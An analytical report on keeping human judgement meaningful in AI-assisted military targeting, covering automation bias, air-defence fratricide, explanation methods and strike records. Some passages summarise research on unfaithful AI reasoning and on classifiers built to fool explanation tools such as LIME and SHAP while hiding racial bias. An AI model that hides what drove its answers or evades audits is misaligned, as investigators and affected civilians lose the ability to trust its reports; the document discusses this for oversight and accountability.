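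Cadets were less likely than civilians to follow wrong AI advice in the aircraft task. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier nine-country survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

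Training is a plausible explanation and the one the study favours, though it concedes that it cannot prove this. The civilians had taken part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets volunteered in return for a small course credit. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is doubtful because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include rounds in which the participant was already right and had nothing to change.

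The cadets will become officers, which makes them more relevant than the general public, but they were answering a 12-minute survey, and their disagreement would not delay a prepared attack. The paper recommends similar tests with sergeants and mid-career officers, who may behave differently.

Advice can also sway moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose on a five-point scale how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a hypothetical war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. Of those, 28 changed again when the same adviser recommended protecting civilians.

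Choosing between millions of soldiers and millions of civilians is closer to a proportionality judgement than naming an aircraft is, but it is still very different from a decision about one building. The months of teamwork make the setting more realistic than a single survey. However, the study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

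Among the cadets, 49% of those advised by the robot changed their decisions, as did 48% of those advised by a human. In the nine-country survey, people switched most often after advice from a human analyst whom the researchers had described as thoroughly tested. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the same deference that staff officers' advice has always received. Software still differs in scale, because a fault in a model can recur on every screen that uses it, while an officer's mistake affects only the files that officer handled.

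### Patriot and Aegis crews

Two American air-defence systems show how far an organisation can shape its operators' habits. The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot can both identify incoming aircraft and missiles automatically and fire without human input. The CSET study compares how the two services used them.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) recounts that the crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. A Patriot later hit a US Navy F-18, and the two incidents killed three people. According to the American news site Breaking Defense, these were two of only 11 Patriot launches.

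Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports, citing an official review, that in the first 30 days Patriot crews might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a threat, it would have produced 41 false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so crews would have had to doubt most alarms.

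The Army's 2002 guidance for Patriot crews made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave so little time, and critics said that training consisted of rote drills. Success in the 1991 Gulf War had also strengthened crews' faith in the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which requires a person to order the engagement, and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified aircraft. Patriot shot down the F-18 after the Army had introduced measures meant to put humans firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that with a poorly trained crew such equipment is "a de facto fully automated system".

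On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones might malfunction. The manual also told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they did not receive the right response, so doubt about the equipment did not always favour the aircraft.

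Reliance on people also did not prevent the worst Aegis accident. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack. According to the CSET study, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. By the measure above, the crew's contribution was negative.

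The comparison can't establish which service's approach is safer, because the two systems faced different threats and the CSET study doesn't give the number of contacts each service's crews identified correctly. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) offers another explanation, attributing both the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot accidents to weaknesses in how armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot failure, long continuous operation made the system's tracking less precise. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, argues more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

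Both explanations can be true. Developers can build a system that misidentifies aircraft, and an army can train its crews to accept the misidentification. An investigator who blames only the operator for confirming the attack will miss both causes.

### Changing the screen

Puscas (2022) stresses in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that operators can use an interface to monitor and override a system only if the interface is usable and they have the right training. Designers have several ways to make an approval more likely to involve judgement, though most of the evidence for these methods is indirect.

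One proposed way to reduce overtrust is to ask for the reviewer's own view before showing the software's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice arrives, or advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, though its participants were planning healthy meals. In the aircraft and drone experiments, all participants answered first and many still deferred to the advice, which gives some reason to doubt the approach. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice before answering, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

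An analyst's first answer is valuable to an investigator even if the analyst later changes it. If an analyst wrote "probably a clinic" and changed it to "command post" ten seconds after seeing the software's score, the software almost certainly influenced the change. Without the first answer, the file would show only that the analyst agreed with the software.

That first view is hard to keep independent because an analyst who opens a file already knows that the software flagged the building. Mixing in one unflagged building for every flagged one would hide this, but it would double the number of files from 6,700 to 13,400. Long use of the software may also change how analysts interpret images. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took the AI away.

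Another remedy is to show alternatives and doubts beside the recommendation. For the supposed command post, the screen could show that "clinic" scored 0.44 against 0.51 for "command post", that the vehicles left in the afternoon, and that a drone is available to watch the building until tomorrow. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together because the cadets in their study tended to follow whichever advice came last. They didn't test this arrangement, and extra explanation can increase misplaced trust.

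More information can also make the important part harder to notice. The CSET study describes the crash of an Air France airliner whose autopilot had shut off. The crew faced so many alerts that they failed to recognise a stall, even though the computer was warning of one. Analysts would probably learn to ignore caveats if a targeting screen showed twelve on every file. Showing only the strongest evidence against a nomination would take less time to read, but somebody would have to decide which evidence is strongest.

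Designers can also require active consent, so that nothing happens until a person approves. The alternative is a veto, where the system proceeds unless someone stops it. Patriot and Aegis both have automatic modes that work by veto. With a veto, an attack can go ahead because an operator was distracted. Active consent removes that danger, but the Patriot crews in semi-automatic mode actively consented to the attacks that brought down the aircraft.

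Consent is more informative if the reviewer has to do something that requires knowledge of the file, such as naming the best evidence for the target and the best evidence against it. If this were required for approvals as well as rejections, rejecting a target would take no more work than approving it. One added minute per file comes to 112 hours over 6,700 files. Under pressure, some reviewers would paste in the same sentence each time, but an investigator could at least see that they had.

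Finally, an armed force can vary the number of human checks with the risk. An empty radar site in a desert might need one reviewer, while a building in a crowded district might need two or three. Suppose a second reviewer, as accurate as reviewer B, checks the 2,600 buildings that B approved, and the two make mistakes independently. Together they would approve 1,458 military buildings and 196 others, so 88% of the approvals would be right instead of 62%. The second check would take another 433 hours at ten minutes a file and would wrongly reject 162 more military buildings.

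A second reviewer improves the list only if they judge the targets independently. If they agree because B approved, the list stays at 62%, even though two people have now approved it. Hiding B's verdict would help, but both reviewers may still read the same misleading summary. Someone must also decide which targets are high-risk. If the software does, a clinic it has mistaken for an isolated depot will get the fewest checks.

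### When the person is the weaker judge

All of these remedies assume that the person has something worth adding, which isn't always true. Before they heard from the robot, Holbrook's participants were wrong in 28% of trials in one experiment and 35% in the other. The crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to believe their equipment. Advice can correct errors as well as cause them. Among participants in the nine-country survey who had done badly during practice, corrections made up about half of the changes after AI advice for those who knew little about AI, and nearly 70% for those who knew a lot.

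The final list can therefore be accurate even when the reviewer scores 0. With an independent second source, the software in the hypothetical city produced a list of 1,865 nominations that was 87% right, and reviewer A, who adds nothing, would leave that accuracy unchanged. Reviewer B, working from the original 6,700 nominations, reaches only 62%. In this example, better software improves accuracy more than a better reviewer does, but combining the two works best, because reviewer B would bring the shorter list to 97%.

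B may not stay that good. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who sees few mistakes stops expecting them. If B came to approve 60% of the wrong nominations instead of 20%, the shorter list would be 91% right, which is better than 87%, but most of B's contribution would be gone.

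Good software can also leave more time for judgement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that systems which reduce mental load also encourage people to hand over judgement, so the outcome depends partly on how commanders use the time they save. They can use it to strike more targets, employ fewer analysts or examine each file more closely. Checking each file on the shorter list for ten minutes would occupy eight analysts for a week, compared with 28 for the original list. A commander who kept all 28 could give each file more than half an hour, enough to look at the images and ask who else is in the building.

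## What an explanation of a machine's recommendation can show

Half an hour with a file is useful only if the file contains something to check the recommendation against, which could be an explanation of the software's output. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a model works in general, from local ones, which account for a single result. A purchasing office testing a new vision model would want a global explanation. People asking about one supposed command post mostly need a local one, which engineers can produce in several ways.

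| Explanation | Use to an analyst | Use to a commander | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Recalculate the score by hand | Ask why a rule exists | Find the rule and perhaps its author |
| Feature attribution | Choose which inputs to check first | Notice that a score rests on one weak report | See how much weight a false input carried |
| Heat map | Know where in the image to look | Notice that the model relied on the house next door | Look for the same fault in other images |
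| Counterfactual | Find the input that the nomination depends on | Learn how narrow the case was | Test whether a false report made a difference |
| Confidence figure | Pick the files that need longer | Compare the file with a standard set for the operation | Compare scores with outcomes over many strikes |
| Written reasons | List the claims to verify | Read the case quickly | Establish what the reader was told |

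### Models simple enough to read

Suppose a scoring program uses only two facts about a building, whether it has an antenna and whether it has heavy vehicle traffic. It starts every building at 0.1, then adds 0.2 for the antenna, 0.3 for the traffic, and another 0.3 if both are present. A building with both gets a score of 0.9. Anyone can explain that score by adding up these numbers, and an officer who thinks the bonus for having both is too large can raise it with whoever wrote the rule.

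Many weapons already work in roughly this way. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) points out that anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio signatures of radar stations and jammers, and that close-in missile defences identify threats mainly by speed and heading. Crews need to predict what these weapons will do, and they can learn to do so without an explanation for each shot.

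It is hard to write rules for recognising a command post in a photograph. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal analysis of opaque AI in weapons, says armed forces use machine learning because the places where they most want automation are cluttered, changing and full of other people. Programmers can't anticipate such settings, and the models that cope with them soon become too complex for a person to picture. Even 17 variables are too many, and a modern vision model has millions of adjustable numbers.

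Many researchers believe that there is a trade-off between accuracy and readability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this in 2019, arguing that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data already come in meaningful categories. If she is right, an armed force could feed the detections of an opaque vision model into a readable scoring program. The analyst would then know exactly how much a detected antenna adds to the score, but if the vision model mistook a drainpipe for an antenna, the analyst would not know why. The Asser Institute (2024) announced a publication by Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers that derives a guideline from IHL for choosing between accuracy and readability when they conflict.

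### Dividing a score among its inputs

If the same four scores came from a neural network whose internal calculations nobody could follow, an engineer could still run the network on each combination of inputs.

| Antenna | Vehicle traffic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

Feature attribution divides the model's score among the inputs that produced it. A widely used method comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a team's earnings among its members, and engineers later put inputs in the place of members and the score in the place of earnings. An input's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the score, taken over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

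$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out input *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in *S* are present. The term in square brackets is how much input *i* adds to the score when it joins *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which the inputs in *S*, and no others, come before *i*.

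Two inputs have two orderings, so each fraction is ½. The antenna raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3 if it comes first and from 0.4 to 0.9 if it comes second.

- Antenna: ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.35
- Traffic: ½ × (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.45

The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between this building's score and the 0.1 it would get with neither input. Shapley proved that his method is the only one that meets all four of these conditions: the shares always add up in this way, members who contribute equally get equal shares, members who contribute nothing get nothing, and when two games are added together, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

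The values are easy to misread. The table gives the building a score of 0.4 without the antenna, but an analyst who sees 0.35 beside the antenna may conclude that the score would be 0.55. The two inputs together add 0.3 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the formula splits that extra 0.3 equally between them. If the threshold for nomination is 0.5, the analyst would wrongly think the building stays on the list without the antenna.

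The result also depends on what counts as "no traffic", which in the table means an empty yard. An engineer might instead compare the building with an ordinary one on a busy street. Suppose that ordinary traffic gives a score of 0.2 without the antenna and 0.6 with it. The antenna's value becomes 0.45 and the traffic's falls to 0.25, so the antenna now has the larger value, although the building, the model and the score of 0.9 are the same. A commander who reads "mainly because of the antenna" would need to know which comparison the engineer chose.

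Real models have many more inputs. Thirty inputs have more than a billion possible combinations, so explanation software usually tries a sample of them and estimates the values from it. For an image, the software may treat patches of the picture as the inputs.

Even a perfect calculation explains only the score. If the supposed antenna is actually a drainpipe and the vehicles are ambulances, the values are still 0.35 and 0.45, because the formula takes the inputs as given. The calculation also doesn't show whether the building was a command post, who else was inside, or whether an attack would be lawful. It does give the analyst a list of things to check, and here the most useful next step would be to look closely at the vehicles.

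### Heat maps, counterfactuals and confidence figures

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's result. For the command post, it might highlight the roof, which fits the nomination, or the yard next door, which would suggest that the model had wrongly linked someone else's vehicles to the building. The map does not show how the model interpreted the highlighted area.

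Wood repeats Rudin's example of a model that analysed a photograph of a dog. The heat map of the evidence that the dog was a Siberian husky looked very similar to the heat map of the evidence that it was a transverse flute. Heat maps could likewise highlight the same roof and mast as evidence for both "command post" and "clinic". An analyst who saw only the map for "command post" would probably find it convincing. Displaying the map for the runner-up category beside it would show that the same features were marked as evidence for both.

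Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would not have nominated the building without the antenna (0.4) or without the traffic (0.3). This is close to what an investigator wants to know. If the traffic data came from a week-old photograph, the counterfactual shows that the building would not have been listed without that photograph. It doesn't show that the attack would not have happened, since an analyst might have proposed the same building from other reports.

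Testing one input at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the building would have scored 0.6 on the antenna alone and 0.7 on the traffic alone. Removing either input would leave the building above the threshold, so neither would seem to matter, even though removing both would have prevented the nomination. An investigator therefore has to test combinations as well, which requires the model, not just a printed explanation.

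A confidence figure such as 0.9 does not explain why the machine made a recommendation. It can still help an analyst decide what to examine if someone has checked such figures against outcomes. But many vision models divide 100% among the categories their developers gave them. If "school" is not one of them, the model can label a school as a command post with high confidence only because it looks even less like the other categories.

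### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can turn any of this into a sentence, for example "Probably a command post, given the rooftop antenna and steady vehicle traffic." The sentence reads like a staff officer's note, and readers may trust it as they would trust such a note. If the language model is describing a vision model's detection, it may have received only the label and the score. In that case, it has given likely reasons for such a label rather than what actually led the vision model to assign it.

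If the language model made the recommendation itself, the reasons it gives are also its own output. Some newer models write out their working before they answer, and that text is more likely to have influenced the result than a justification written afterwards. In either case, an analyst can treat each statement as a claim to verify. If the model cites "steady traffic", the analyst should be able to find dated images that show it. If there are none, the file doesn't support the claim, however the model reached its recommendation.

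### Whether the explanation matches the cause

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. An explanation can cite a true fact and still be unfaithful. If a model nominated a building as a target because of the shape of its courtyard, then "because of the antenna" is an unfaithful explanation, even if the building has an antenna.

The basic test of an explanation is to change the input and see whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. For example, an engineer can digitally paint out the antenna. If the score stays at 0.9, an explanation that attributed 0.35 to the antenna was probably unfaithful, although the engineer must also check that the painted patch has not itself distorted the score.

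Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a cruder test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned numbers in image models with random ones and drew the heat maps again. Some methods traced edges in the picture and produced almost the same maps as before, so their maps could not have explained what the models had learned. Other methods passed, so an armed force that buys heat maps needs to know which method its supplier uses.

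A supplier can also build a model to make explanation software give misleading results. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues attacked two common attribution tools, one of which estimates Shapley values. The tools feed a model many altered inputs that often look unlike real data. The researchers built classifiers that detected the altered inputs and showed no racial bias on them, but discriminated by race on real cases. The explanations often pointed to irrelevant features. Nothing suggests that a military supplier has done this, but an investigator who may have to question a supplier's product should not rely on the supplier's explanations alone.

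To test a language model's stated reasons, researchers plant an influence on its answer and check whether the reasons mention it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tried two influences in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, the right answer to every example question in the prompt was option A. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer. Each influence made the models more likely to give the answer it favoured. The user's suggestion had the larger effect, lowering one model's average accuracy across 13 kinds of task by 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the influence and often argued for the wrong answer.

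Models that reason at length before answering are better at disclosing what influenced their answers, but they still often leave it out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left the hint out was on average longer than the reasoning that included it, so a long justification is not a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced it. In a targeting file, a line reading "previously assessed as hostile" could similarly determine the answer without appearing in the reasons.

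Planted hints are artificial, and results on ordinary questions look better. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that consistently answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, has evidently fitted the argument to the answer. They found this pattern in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The low figure doesn't contradict the Anthropic result for the same model, because the pairs detect one kind of rationalisation, while the hints test whether a model discloses a particular influence. Newer models may behave differently. Written reasoning can help people notice a fault, but if it doesn't mention an influence, that is only weak evidence that the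 influence was absent.

### Better decisions or easier acceptance

Zhang and colleagues note that researchers measure both the quality of explanations and their effects on people, such as trust, satisfaction and performance. An explanation can raise trust without improving performance.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues found this effect in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Their participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations improved their results no more than showing only the AI's confidence. The explanations also made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. If explanations affected reviewers of nominations in the same way, the reviewers would approve more nominations, both right and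 wrong, and their score on the earlier measure would hardly change.

People can also miss a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

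Results were more encouraging in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), for which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's advice. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI highlighted its route, since they could follow the line and see whether it crossed a wall. In easy mazes the highlighting made little difference. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that explanations help when they reduce that effort.

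None of these participants was choosing targets, and the maze results apply only partly to targeting. With a box around the supposed antenna and a link to the full-resolution image, an analyst can check in seconds whether it is an antenna, but no highlight makes it as quick to check whether the people below are soldiers. An analyst who easily confirms the antenna may feel that they have also confirmed the command post.

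Designers of military systems sometimes expect more from explanations. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* describes a ship-protection assistant with explanations at every layer, meant to help the user understand its support and so take responsibility for the decision. The paper also claims that asking for user feedback on whether a vessel is civil or military "guarantees" proportionality. The experiments do not support this guarantee. A persuasive explanation of a wrong classification may make a sailor more likely to confirm it, and even when a vessel is correctly identified as military, proportionality still requires weighing the expected civilian harm.

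### DARPA's programme and its aftermath

Much of this research grew out of the Explainable AI programme, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched in 2016 on the premise that soldiers would need explanations to understand, appropriately trust and manage intelligent machines. As DARPA was about to assess the programme's first phase, Salmanowitz (2018) suggested in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that operators could study a weapon's explanations in simulations before deciding which tasks to delegate to it. Responsibility for later problems could then be traced to the people who made that choice. She also raised the possibility of a weapon that would attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria.

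She made all this conditional on the programme's success. Testing in simulation remains a sensible use of explanations, because engineers can repeat a test and compare the explanation with what the model does. Using an explanation to decide whether a weapon may fire is riskier. If the explanation doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision, a weapon that has mistaken ambulances for army trucks can produce an acceptable explanation and fire.

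The programme ended in 2021 with mixed results. Its managers, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, reported in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021) that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough. The effort of interpreting them could also make users do worse. These findings fit the later maze studies fairly well.

DARPA's teams had mostly been explaining classifiers and robots. Language models then changed the problem, because a system that writes fluent reasons on request can appear to have solved it. Official interest in explainability also seems to have weakened. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, complains in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that recent NATO and American-led documents give explainability less weight than earlier ones did. He suspects that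 governments have put off explanation to focus on development.

### Wood's case for familiarity over explanation

Wood doubts that soldiers will gain much from explanations, even if engineers improve them. When a weapon attacks without supervision, nobody is there to read them. Reading them beforehand wouldn't help much either, because a list of everything that might affect the weapon's behaviour would be too long to use. When a person does supervise, a short explanation leaves out the subtle factors that cause mistakes, while a full one takes time and expertise the person doesn't have.

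Wood also worries that commanders may assume someone trained on one explainable system can operate another, and that an armed force may treat explainability as a formality to complete before deployment. Engineers don't face the same pressures as commanders. They can spend days on a single error, compare it with others and repair the model, so he thinks explanations belong mainly in design and troubleshooting.

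*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) recommends that soldiers work with an AI system much as a handler works with a dog. A handler predicts a particular dog better than an animal psychologist who knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. Wood proposes that a system's future handlers should be present while developers train it. They would learn what data it was trained on, try to make it fail, and help repair it after a mistake. The handler would then be responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is when letting the dog off the leash.

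Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that commanders should, by default, not use opaque software. They treat a commander's judgement as a limited supply that fatigue and overload use up, so a commander facing several threats at once might reasonably let a system intercept incoming missiles to keep enough judgement for the other decisions. But a commander who doesn't understand the system well enough to set limits on it should not deploy it.

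Wood cites the *Vincennes* as a failure that explanations would not have prevented, since the crew misread a situation that their equipment had tracked correctly. The case supports his point that poor teamwork can cause failure even when a system is transparent, but one case can't show that familiarity generally works better than explanation. He concedes in a footnote that explanations might help a handler who already knows the system or might create a false sense of security, and that only empirical research can settle the question.

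The analogy with dogs is weaker for targeting software than for a weapon that a crew operates every day. A handler finds out quickly whether the dog has found explosives, but an analyst may never learn whether a building was military. After a year, the analyst may know the model's habits very well but still know little about its errors. Hidden test files with known answers would provide some of the missing feedback, so Wood's proposal depends on them or something similar.

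Models also change faster than dogs. Wood and Rebera observe that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. Handlers would also have less time to get to know it. When the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models with those of other companies, whatever feel its officers had developed for Claude lost much of its value. Few of the more than 100,000 people with access to the Maven Smart System could have attended the training of its models. Because faults spread through networked software, Wood wants people to supervise it more closely than a dog would need. An armed force might manage this for a few specialists but hardly for every user.

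### Stating the facts behind an attack

Sullivan's objection to relying on opaque systems is legal. A commander has to verify that a target is military, and the Lieber Institute article argues that this is difficult without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the software weighed it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also lists opacity among the things that erode a decision-maker's capacity to apply the law. A handler's familiarity doesn't remove this difficulty, because even if the model is usually right about similar buildings, the commander needs facts about the particular building.

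But the commander can often get those facts without any explanation of the model. The file on the command post could contain a dated photograph of the roof, the times at which vehicles came and went, and the estimated source of the radio signal with its margin of error. A commander who has read these can say why the building seemed military, and others can show if that judgment was wrong. Shapley values would add only which of these facts had moved the score. Wood can accept Sullivan's demand to that extent, because a duty to know the evidence does not require knowing how a neural network processed it.

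*Algorithmic fog of war* supports a similar division of labour, although it concludes that fully opaque weapons could violate international law. It argues that commanders can't realistically be expected to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake. At that point they need a reasonable understanding of how the system will behave in the circumstances. Detailed interpretation should take place earlier, during design and testing, and again afterwards if something goes wrong. The paper deals mainly with weapons that act physically and leaves out software that only supports decisions, whose users may have more time to read an explanation.

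Sullivan's argument is stronger when software combines hundreds of weak signs, as programs may do when they flag people whose daily habits resemble those of known suspects. If 200 inputs together raised a person's score by 0.8, each contributed 0.004 on average. Listing all 200 would explain the score, but no commander could turn the list into an ordinary statement of why this person was a fighter. Familiarity with the program wouldn't help either, since a feeling that it is reliable is not evidence about the person. Unless someone finds separate evidence that is sufficient on its own, the default that Wood and Rebera recommend and the duty that Sullivan describes both count against relying on the score.

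Even when the facts shown to a commander are plain, the software may have selected them. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) compares this commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that the accused was seen near the murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out an alibi recorded on video. She decides to charge an innocent man, mainly because of what the officer left out. The paper concludes that reasoning over a subset of data chosen by a language-model agent is not human judgement in any substantive sense.

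That conclusion seems too strong for a commander who has the time and access to search the rest of the data. The comparison fits a commander who sees only a summary, and the usual explanations of the nomination would not help in that case. Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs the program received. If nobody entered the report that patients were using the back door, the report has no share of the 0.9 and will not appear on the list, however faithful the explanation is. Somebody has to look for it in sources the software did not use.

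## What a record must hold to show who decided

Suppose someone had reported patients using the back door of the building believed to be a command post. The report may never have reached headquarters. It may have been in the target file but not on the commander's screen, or the commander may have seen it and approved the attack anyway. Each possibility points to a different person, and an investigator needs a record made at the time to establish which is true, because people's memories won't be reliable enough months later.

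### From the investigator's questions to the contents

To learn who proposed the building, an investigator starts with the source data. The record should show when each sensor collected its data and when the data entered the file. Otherwise a week-old photograph loaded this morning will look new. The investigator also needs the version of every model that handled the data, its output (including the runner-up category) and the threshold the score had to reach. The record should also show who set the threshold and what it was before.

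To learn whether anybody judged the building, the investigator needs to know what each person could see, what they opened and for how long. Someone may leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, but nobody can read six pages in four seconds. This part of the record should also contain initial opinions, changes of mind, and objections with the reply to each. It should include any legal advice and the facts the adviser received, because advice that an attack is lawful means little if the adviser wrongly believed the building was empty.

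Authorisation is the shortest field because it needs only a name, a time and the terms of the approval. The last field is the outcome, which staff must be able to update because the first damage assessment may be wrong. A short record for the command post might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source data | Radio intercept, 11 March, 22:15, accurate to 50 metres. Drone image, 12 March, 09:40, cloud over half the yard. Image analyst's note, 12 March, 13:30: "Possibly a command post. Vehicles have left." |
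| Model version | Vision model 4.2, which replaced 4.1 at 02:00 on 12 March. The release officer authorised the change. |
| Output | Command post 0.51, clinic 0.44. Combined score 0.83. Fourth of 212 nominations, in order of score and distance from an aircraft. |
| Threshold | 0.80. The operations officer lowered it from 0.85 on 10 March. |
| Summary | "Command post with vehicles in yard." The language model's instructions allowed two sentences. |
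| Analyst | 14:02 to 14:09. Opened two of six images. First view: "unclear". View after seeing the score: "command post". |
| Objection | 14:20: the image analyst asked for another drone pass. 14:24: the operations officer refused because the aircraft had to leave by 16:00. |
| Legal advice | 14:31: the adviser, who had only the summary, replied "lawful if it is a command post and no civilians are present". |
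| Commander's screen | 14:50: summary, score, rank and proposed aircraft, with "confirm" highlighted. The note, the clinic score and the objection were behind a "details" button. |
| Commander | Screen open for 40 seconds. Did not press "details". Approved at 14:51. |
| Outcome | Attack at 15:10. Reports of dead civilians at 17:30. Residents say the building was a clinic. |

The commander authorised this attack, but the record also connects other people to it. The vision model flagged the building, which made the list only because the operations officer had lowered the threshold. The same officer turned down the request for another look. The legal adviser set two conditions, and the record does not show that anybody checked either. The record still has gaps, because it leaves out any conversation in the corridor that nobody wrote down.

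### What goes missing with each field

Without the entry for the commander's screen, the investigator couldn't tell whether the commander chose to disregard the image analyst's doubts. The commander may never have seen them, because an interface designer had put them behind a button. But the file would still contain the doubts and the commander's name on the approval, so the investigator could easily conclude that the commander knew of the doubts and went ahead. Opening the file on today's software wouldn't show what the commander saw if the layout has changed, so the system has to save what it displayed at the time.

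Without the threshold entry, the software would appear to have proposed the building by itself. The full record shows that a score of 0.83 would have failed two days earlier, so the building qualified only because the operations officer lowered the threshold. A record that stored only the current threshold of 0.80 would show that the building qualified but not that anyone had recently lowered the threshold.

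The model version matters because the supplier may have changed the model again since the strike. If engineers test version 4.3 on the old image and it outputs "clinic", the supplier can claim that the model works and that the analyst made the mistake. If the record shows that version 4.2 was used, engineers can test that version and 4.1 instead. If 4.1 outputs "clinic" and 4.2 outputs "command post", the update that the release officer authorised introduced the error. If both output "command post", the fault is older, and the investigator has to look at the training data or the image.

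In all three cases the commander's name remains in the record. A sparse record is more likely to identify the commander than the other people involved, because the approval is the entry armed forces are most likely to keep.

### Linking the entries

Unlike a list of entries, a provenance graph shows which document came from which. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes the history of a piece of data in terms of entities (data or documents), activities (the steps that use or produce them) and agents (the people, organisations or programs that bear some responsibility for a step).

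| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Drone image, vision model 4.2 | Label "command post" | Vision program |
| Fusion and scoring | Label, intercept, image analyst's note | Target file with score | Scoring program |
| Summary | Target file, instructions | One-line summary | Language model |
| Approval | Summary, score, rank | Attack order | Commander |

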